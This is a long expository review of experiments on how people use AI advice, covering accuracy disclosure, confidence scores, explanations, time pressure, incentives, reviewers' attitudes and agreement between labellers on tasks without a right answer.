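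The evidence that disclosure restored accuracy is weaker than it looks. With the weakest AI, people who knew its accuracy got roughly 25% of answers right before seeing any advice and 25% at the end. People who didn't know it went from roughly 31% to 26%. The groups differed mainly in where they started, and the group that started lower had fewer correct answers to lose. Switching fell from 22% to 14%, which is better evidence that disclosure changed what people did.

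People who were told the AI's accuracy also followed a weak AI too often and a strong one too rarely. They switched to the weak AI's answer on 14% of transcripts, even though they knew it was right only 20% of the time and a random guess among the three contestants would be right a third of the time. When people knew that the strongest AI was right 60% of the time, their final answers were right 46% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. They had estimated their own accuracy at about 60% too, but it was about 37%. To decide whether to follow an AI, reviewers need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's.

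### Accuracy on similar cases

An accuracy figure can be more informative if it applies only to cases like the one under review. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of figure with 272 participants, who used facts such as age, education and type of work to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right on 80% of the cases.

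Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a decision tree, to find out where the AI tended to fail. The tree used the same facts to predict whether the AI would be right. It sorted cases into groups, and the researchers calculated the AI's accuracy in each group. Participants might then see that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for similar people. The researchers describe this as the AI communicating its strengths and weaknesses. Other participants saw only the prediction, or the prediction with either the overall accuracy figure or a confidence score for the case.

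In the table, the last three columns compare the odds of following the AI with those for people who saw only its prediction.

| Information shown | Participants' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong, figure signalled doubt | AI wrong, figure was reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| With confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
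| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People without any AI help scored 78.0%. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made people follow it slightly more often whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions could be due to chance, and their accuracy hardly changed. People were more accurate with the two figures that varied between cases, because they followed the AI more when it was right and less when the figure gave reason to doubt it.

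The figures did harm when they were misleading. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers had chosen these so that four came with a reassuring figure. On those four, both figures made people more likely to accept the AI's mistake. People apparently took the figures at face value, so the figures helped only to the extent that they correctly indicated whether the AI was right.

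Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases calibrated their trust slightly better than showing them confidence scores. But the differences in how the two groups responded to the AI's mistakes could be due to chance, and the confidence group scored a point higher overall. Participants didn't see what the similar cases had in common, because the researchers feared that the full tree would overwhelm people. Naming the AI's weakness, such as poor results for self-employed people, might work differently.

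### Overconfident and underconfident AI

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. An overconfident AI is right less often than its scores imply, and an underconfident one is right more often.

A calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. Suppose two calibrated AIs are each right 70% of the time. One gives every verdict a score of 70%, while the other gives half of its verdicts 90% and half 50%. A reviewer can use only the second AI's scores to see where to be careful. If her own judgment is right 65% of the time on both halves, the best she can do with the first AI is copy every verdict and get 70% right. With the second, she can copy the 90% verdicts, judge the rest herself and get 77.5% right.

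*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of miscalibrated confidence scores. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could revise their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

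In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without feedback, then judged 30 more. In the second, another 126 people learned before practising whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also received feedback on each practice answer and, at the end of practice, on their own accuracy and the AI's. Nobody received feedback on the final 30 photographs.

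| AI's average confidence | Calibration statement and feedback | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
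| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Misuse means following wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting correct advice. The misuse and disuse rates have different denominators from the share of advice adopted, so they are only useful for comparing groups. Without the statement and feedback, overconfidence increased misuse and underconfidence increased disuse. Both reduced the gain in accuracy by about five points.

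People shown calibrated confidence scores did better than the AI. Unaided people were right on 65.1% of the photographs, and the 11.9-point gain with calibrated scores would bring them to about 77%, compared with 70% for the AI. With miscalibrated scores, they would have reached only about 72%.

Only about a quarter of people with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem without help, compared with about three quarters of those given the statement and feedback. People then misused the overconfident AI less, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. These effects largely cancelled out, so the gain in accuracy hardly changed.

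This seems to be because people who learned to doubt the scores also began to doubt the answers, which were as accurate as before. Their trust ratings for the overconfident AI's predictions averaged 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and a lack of confidence as a lack of skill.

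The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. People who subtracted 20 points from the average score of 80% would have put the AI's accuracy at 60%, below their own, and had good reason to reject its advice. But this can't explain the result for the underconfident AI. That warning's example had a 20-point gap in the other direction, which should have made people follow the AI much more, yet they adopted only slightly more of its advice. General distrust fits both results better.

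After the warning, people had to correct the scores in their heads. Developers can instead recalibrate the scores before showing them, as Agarwal and colleagues did with GPT-4o's, but the correction can fail if the AI is later used on a different mix of items.

### Uncertainty for a whole answer or its parts

A single score for an answer with several claims can hide differences in how reliable those claims are. For example, a chatbot may be reliable on what a disease is but unreliable on how to treat it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed scores help. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions each. Participants saw answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and could check them by following links or searching the web.

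One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with each word shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when generating it.

The shading came from the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, the method takes their geometric mean, 60%, which gives an uncertainty of 40%. This measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. A model might split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" in a correct sentence, or assign a high probability to every word in a false one.

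None of the displays made people reliably more accurate. People were right 65.7% of the time with no uncertainty information, 61.7% with one percentage, 64.6% with the diagram and 64.8% with shaded words. However, shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no sign that the increase was limited to the AI's correct answers. Perhaps people assumed that the unshaded words had been checked.

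The diagram had a different effect. People who saw it were less sure of their own answers, but they were also less likely to click the links (an estimated 32%, compared with 56% without uncertainty information) or search the web (25% compared with 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. That would save time if its percentages were reliable, but the researchers deliberately left them overconfident, as scores from current methods often are. The percentages came from prompting the model to rate its uncertainty, while the shading came from token probabilities, so the experiment compares ways of estimating uncertainty as well as levels of detail.

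### Explanations that raise agreement

An explanation might reveal a mistake that an accuracy or confidence score can't, especially to a reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. Participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience and, in the second half of the experiment, personality fit. Fit had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right decision. Participants knew that the AI never received the fit rating.

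Participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw a brief or an extensive version of the model's reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without fit ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with fit ratings | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
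| Gain in accuracy from fit ratings | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the fit ratings well, but those who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more and gained less from information the AI lacked. Recording their own decision first didn't prevent this. The smaller gain probably overstates the harm, because part of it comes from a higher starting point. In the first half, when the AI had all the information that people had, seeing its reasoning made them modestly more accurate by leading them to follow the AI.

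The same pattern appeared in real work at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for improving access to health care and decided whether each should advance to the next round. Some worked without AI, some saw only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

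Screeners who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who had none. Adding a rationale made no difference to how often they followed the AI on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria they followed it 12 percentage points more often. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

A language model generates its recommendation and its rationale by the same process, so the rationale is not independent evidence for the recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the 3,002 decisions, found that AI recommendations improved screeners' decisions whether or not they came with rationales. Adding rationales made screeners follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve their decisions further.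 There were also signs that rationales led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

The newest version of the research is less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in this version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who saw rationales followed more of the AI's mistaken advice to reject proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through. Rejecting a good proposal matters in a first round because it gets no further review, whereas a weak proposal that gets through will be reviewed again.

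The researchers attribute the harm to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Their earlier analysis of mouse clicks only partly fits this explanation. Screeners who looked more closely at the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. But they may have looked more closely because they already doubted the recommendation, so the clicks don't show that rationales encouraged checking.

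Explanations can also make people distrust an AI without helping them find its mistakes. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher or a professor. An AI made a recommendation and highlighted the words it was based on. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gendered words such as "he" or "she" instead of relevant ones such as "research". They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

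DHInsights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople assessed images of skin lesions. That study, too, found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction might sometimes do more harm than good.

### Explanations that people can check

The clearest success for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In one, students worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern. The other used logic questions like those on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In the main experiments, the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

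On the visual puzzles, students scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no reliable difference. In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made the students more confident.

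The logic questions gave a very different result.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its correct answers and correct its mistakes. Students who saw the explanations scored higher than the AI's 60% accuracy, a result called complementarity. Each group had only 20 students, and they all saw the same four wrong answers, so a few explanations with obvious flaws could account for much of the improvement. The tasks also used different models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions.

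Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference between the tasks. A student can compare a written explanation with a written argument line by line, but has to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The AI's probabilities also differed between the tasks. On the logic questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor warning of mistakes.

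On the visual puzzles, students didn't take full advantage of the useful information in the AI's probabilities. Those who saw the probabilities scored 60.5%. Accepting the AI's choice when it gave its top option a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise keeping the student's answer, would have raised their accuracy to 69.5%. However, the researchers worked out this rule after collecting the data.

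Bayes' rule shows what separates useful information from mere persuasion:

odds that the AI is right = odds beforehand × (chance of seeing this information if the AI is right / chance of seeing it if the AI is wrong)

Suppose an AI is right on 75% of items, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should raise a reviewer's confidence in a verdict only from 75% to 77%. If her confidence rises much further, she is trusting the verdict more than the evidence justifies. Now suppose she can check the steps, and finds a flaw in half of the explanations for wrong verdicts but only 5% of those for right ones. Finding no flaw should raise her confidence from 75% to 85%, and finding one should lower it to 23%.

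This helps explain why the hiring managers gained so little from the AI's reasoning. The AI didn't know a candidate's personality fit, so its reasoning would have been the same whether the fit was excellent or terrible, and couldn't reveal the mistakes that the managers were best placed to catch. At MIT Solve, rationales raised compliance only on subjective criteria, where screeners had fewer facts to check them against.

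Confidence scores likewise help reviewers tell the AI's mistakes from its correct verdicts only if the mistakes tend to get lower scores, as half of the mistakes did in the income experiment. On the deception tasks studied by Xu and colleagues, the AI was as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, so showing its confidence could have changed how much people followed it but not how well they chose when to follow it.

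## Expertise, practice, time pressure and incentives

One display is unlikely to suit every reviewer. The break-even point rises with the reviewer's own accuracy, so an output that helps a novice can hurt an expert. In the DeepMind study, practised fact-checkers did worse when they saw the AI's full output, and the benefit of the hybrid confirmation tree depended on the tie-breaker's skill. Deadlines, pay and supervision could also change how closely a reviewer follows the AI. An organization can't write a rule for every combination of these factors, so it needs to know which ones matter most.

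### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous, because the test can miss mutations if that percentage is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts assessed 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen from the start. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

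This design gives a baseline for each person without asking anyone to commit to an answer just before seeing the AI's. When the experts saw the AI's answers, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

The researchers then modelled each assisted estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's.

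| Images | Weight on the expert's unaided estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight the experts gave the AI's estimates as anchoring, but a weight near one half is also sensible when the AI is about as accurate as the expert. The last two rows suggest that the experts could partly tell good estimates from bad ones.

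The weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group assessed the images twice without AI. Suppose the true figure is 40%, an expert first estimates 20%, and the AI estimates 42%. Her first estimate was unusually far off, so on a second look she might say 35% even without seeing the AI's estimate. The model would count this as movement towards the AI.

On a separate scale from 0 to 1, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the countdown also made unaided estimates less accurate, which gave experts a good reason to rely more on the AI. It would also have reduced the weight on those estimates in the model, regardless of how much the AI influenced the experts.

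The DNA test required at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, an expert moved to the correct side with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the 38 errors to the AI, but some might have happened on a second look without it. The countdown didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger (27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4). With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

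Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. The model predicts that someone with over 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower on the reliance scale than someone with under five years, although only two participants had under five years. Lower reliance could mean rejecting good advice as well as bad, so this result doesn't show that experience improved their use of the AI.

Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. They rated their confidence in the assisted estimates after making them, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than confidence leading them to agree.

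### Deadlines, pay and extra work

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online workers sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake under different kinds of pressure. The workers judged each of 24 reviews before seeing advice from an AI that was right on half of them. They earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. On a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and on another third, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

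The time limit lowered accuracy. Workers took about 20 seconds per review instead of their usual 30, even though the limit allowed 30. A visible countdown may therefore lower accuracy even when reviewers have enough time.

Among workers who saw explanations, the time limit seemed to lower both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Haduong and Smith suggest that rushed workers relied on the AI more, but that alone would have led them to accept correct advice more often. If both measures really fell, workers became worse at telling good advice from bad. Both declines could be due to chance, because in their statistical models, the researchers found a reliable effect of time pressure only on accuracy.

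The threat of losing money made workers spend 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Unaided people do little better than guessing on this task, so the workers may not have known what to look for even when they read more carefully.

Pay also made no difference in a much larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to each check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control the errors. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the others. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong for everyone.

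The researchers also offered a random half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures had a clear effect on how well people checked the last seven. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so one that was larger or easier to win might have worked. The early figures may have mattered little because people could check each new figure against its table.

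A third random change did affect behaviour. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, so rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it. These participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

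Beck and colleagues present this as evidence that people take shortcuts, but the shortcut didn't lower accuracy, even though the AI was wrong on most of the figures. With a better AI, there would be more correct figures to reject by mistake, so the extra work might improve accuracy. It would still be a poor choice for an organization that mainly wants to catch the AI's errors.

The type of error mattered far more than any of these changes. People caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in their instructions. Each type appeared in only a few tables, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that teaching reviewers the rules would help more than paying them a bonus.

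### Attitudes to AI

About a week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey of their attitudes to AI and automation. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures.

The task favoured sceptics because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure 43%. The study also measured attitudes instead of assigning them, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked.

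*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues) found a similar pattern among 295 people who judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was right half the time. The researchers told some participants that the guidance came from an AI and others that it came from people, but this made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how often participants followed the guidance.

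Participants agreed with the guidance on 76% of faces when it was right and 43% when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues interpret this as strategic use of the guidance. But people in an earlier study judged 67% of faces correctly without guidance. Anyone that accurate who ignored the guidance would still agree with it 67% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. By that baseline, the guidance raised agreement by 9 or 10 percentage points whether it was right or wrong. Wrong guidance may have harmed accuracy more than right guidance helped, because people in the earlier study averaged about 71% correct on the faces that the researchers chose.

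Among people who thought the guidance came from an AI, those with more favourable attitudes to AI scored lower on the discrimination measure d′. Each extra point on a five-point attitude scale was associated with a d′ about 0.19 lower, compared with an average of 0.87. The link was not detectable among people who thought the guidance came from other people. This suggests that enthusiasm for AI led people to trust guidance labelled as AI, but the finding is only a correlation. Participants completed the questionnaire after the task, and only one of its two attitude scales showed the link.

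Both experiments used an unreliable AI, which was wrong on half of the faces and more than half of the emissions figures. The results support choosing sceptical reviewers to audit an inaccurate system, but they don't show that sceptics would be better at reviewing an accurate one.

### When others can see how much reviewers rely on AI

Reviewers may also follow an AI less because they worry about how relying on it looks to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork to label 50 blurred images. They chose one of 16 categories for each image, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. They knew that a human resources specialist would score their work and that the scores would influence who was rehired at double the pay.

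For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw switching |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
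| Workers who did better than the AI | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers held back even though they knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate each worker would be on the same task with the same help. Some workers also learned that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform, but this made no difference.

Workers whose switching was visible followed the AI's recommendations less often, but they were no better at choosing when to switch. Almog took the results of the workers whose switching was private and cancelled 14% of their switches at random. This reduced their average gain from the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 points, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose switching was visible.

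Their fear of seeming too dependent on the AI had some basis. When rehired workers later scored one another, they added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of switching. But by those weights, holding back would still lower a worker's score overall, because switching 4.3 percentage points less often would add about 1.5 points, while the 2.7-percentage-point drop in accuracy would take off about 2.7.

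Random assignment makes this strong evidence that visibility made workers rely less on the AI. The effect might differ in size in a long-term job, where managers know their staff. Relying less on the AI hurt accuracy because the AI was much better at the task than the workers, but it might have helped if the AI had been poor.

The experiment also suggests a hidden drawback of judge-first display, which records every time a reviewer replaces her own answer with the AI's. An organization that needs these records to improve its system could withhold them from the managers who assess her.

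### How reviewers change over time

Most experiments on showing AI output last a single session. Over several months, a reviewer might learn where the AI fails, stop checking it, start ignoring it, or lose some of her own skill. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects. As a hypothetical example of these effects, suppose four otherwise similar groups of reviewers reach their tenth week.

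| AI help in weeks 1–9 | AI help in week 10 | Accuracy in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | Yes | 74% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

The immediate effect of AI help is the 8-point gain for reviewers who get it for the first time. The habituation effect is how much earlier use changes the performance of reviewers who have the AI now, here a loss of 4 points. Together, these give the global effect, a gain of 4 points over never having the AI. The skilling effect is how much earlier use changes performance once the AI is gone. Here it is also a loss of 4 points, which suggests that reviewers have lost some of their own skill. A single-session experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

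Running a longer trial doesn't solve the problem if the researchers decide at random, item by item, whether to show the AI's output. Reviewers in such a trial see the output on only some items, so they don't develop the habits of people who see it every time. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for several simple models of behaviour. In one, people agree with the AI more as they use it more, whether it is right or wrong. Over a long trial, the error in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

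−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of items with AI output, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much constant exposure raises agreement with the AI. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, constant exposure raises agreement by 20 points, and the trial shows the output on half of the items. Agreement then rises by only 10 of the 20 points. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy, because the AI is right on 80% of items and wrong on 20%. The trial therefore underestimates the benefit of constant display by 6 points.

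Wang and Baiocchi recommend instead randomly assigning reviewers to schedules, so that some always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose access at different times. This "stepped double wedge" design can estimate all four effects, but each comparison uses fewer people. In simulations with the 20-point rise in agreement, it needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the global effect more accurately than item-by-item assignment. With a 5-point rise, it needed nearly 3,700. The design also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, which is unlikely if the developer keeps updating it.

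Company records can cover longer periods than experiments, but they lack random assignment. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) analysed six months of records from Docyt, the accounting software company where they work. The software suggested categories for financial transactions, and 483 bookkeepers confirmed or corrected them in 541,621 reviews. They confirmed 71% of the suggestions. The records don't include independently checked answers, so the researchers counted a correction as successful if no other reviewer later overturned it.

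By this measure, experience made little difference. Between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived, whether the bookkeeper had worked with the client for less than a week or more than 16 weeks. Sinha and Pandey conclude that good judgment about when to correct the AI is a stable trait rather than something people learn on the job.

The records can't support that conclusion. Survival rates were already near 99% in the first week, which left almost no room for improvement. The researchers also measured experience separately for each client, so a bookkeeper with ten years' experience would count as new when she took on another client. A correction can also survive because nobody looks at it again. Most importantly, the measure leaves out wrong suggestions that bookkeepers confirmed, so it can't show whether they became more or less likely to miss the AI's errors.

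Sinha and Pandey also warn against judging reviewers by how decisively they work. They gave each bookkeeper-client pair a decisiveness score based on speed, consistency and how rarely the bookkeeper reversed a decision. Among pairs with few reversals, they compared those where at least 85% of corrections survived with the rest. Average survival was 99.2% in the first group and 5.2% in the second, but the second group had the higher average decisiveness score (76.2 against 70.1).

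The researchers used survival to form the groups, which makes the contrast look more dramatic than it is. Almost 99% of all corrections survived, so the low-survival group must have made only a tiny share of them, and its figures may rest on a few corrections per pairing. The warning is still sensible, since a bookkeeper who works fast may be an expert or may not be checking. To find out, a company could have someone else independently review a random sample of the suggestions she confirmed, as well as her corrections.

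## Tasks without an agreed right answer

Many review tasks have no agreed right answer. Two competent people can disagree about whether an interview excerpt expresses mistrust, how good a translation is, or whether a conference should accept a paper. Without a right answer to compare against, researchers can't calculate over-reliance or a break-even point, so they often measure how much reviewers agree with each other.

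As with the hybrid confirmation tree, agreement is better evidence when the judgments are made separately. Two reviewers who have seen the same AI suggestion may agree only because they both accepted it.

### How copying raises agreement

Suppose two coders and an AI separately decide whether a theme applies to each of 100 interview excerpts. The coders agree on 70 excerpts. The AI gives the same answer as both coders on 45 of these and the opposite answer on 25. On the 30 excerpts where the coders disagree, its answer matches only one coder's.

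Now suppose the coders see the AI's labels from the start. In four out of five cases where a coder would have disagreed with the AI, she accepts its label without thinking any harder about the excerpt.

| | Coders alone | Coders shown the AI's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders agree with the AI | 45 | 85 |
| Both coders disagree with the AI | 25 | 1 |
| Coders disagree with each other | 30 | 14 |
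| Agreement between coders | 70% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| AI's score on labels the coders agree on | 64% | 99% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures assume that the coders and the AI each label half the items yes. Neither coder has learned anything, and agreement would rise by the same amount whether the AI's labels were better or worse than the coders' own.

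The last row shows how the AI would score if a company graded it against the coders' agreed labels. The AI's labels are the same in both columns, but its score rises from 64% (45 of 70) to 99% (85 of 86) because the coders copied most of their agreed labels from it.

A third coder who works alone can reveal the problem. Suppose she agrees with the AI on 60% of excerpts, and with each of the first two coders on 70% when they work alone. After the first two see the AI's labels, they agree with each other more often, but each agrees with her on only 62%.

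### Suggested labels for conversations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions from the start, either as a list below the text or already highlighted on the form.

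| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an AI applies wrong labels or misses right ones. The 0.79 comes from people who saw the suggestions as a list. People who saw suggestions took longer, possibly because they also had to rate them. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

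The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Working alone, people applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the least common of three personal motivations for getting vaccinated. With a list of suggestions, they applied it to 19 excerpts, and it tied for second most common.

Some of those extra labels may be right. A person choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind her of it. GPT-4 may also have understood some labels differently from the crowdworkers. The experiment can't distinguish helpful reminders from copying, because the unaided majority's labels aren't definitive either. But the score of 0.79 isn't a fair measure of GPT-4's quality, since GPT-4 influenced the labels used to score it.

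Using suggestions from a model other than the one being evaluated might not solve the problem. Labels from Llama, Meta's model, had an F1 score of 0.62 when compared with GPT-4's labels, but 0.44 when compared with those of unaided people. Labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably inflate Llama's score too.

### Marked errors in translations

Developers of translation systems hire professional translators to mark errors and score the output. When two systems are similar in quality, differences between raters can hide which is better, so consistent scoring is valuable.

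In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan gave translators English-to-German translations in which a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. The translators could change, remove or add marks, and then scored each passage from 0 to 100 without a suggested score from the tool.

| | No marks shown | AI's marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
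| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two translators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between a translator's own scores two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Time per marked error fell by more than half, but mainly because translators ended up with over three times as many marked errors. They also agreed more on the scores, which they chose themselves, but seeing the same marked errors may have pushed their scores in the same direction.

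The translators were still paying attention. When the researchers inserted nonsense that the tool left unmarked, translators who saw the tool's other marks caught 71% of it, compared with 56% for those who saw none. They also accepted fewer of the tool's marks just after it missed nonsense (73%) than just before (84%). But they scored the damaged passage lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unaided translators.

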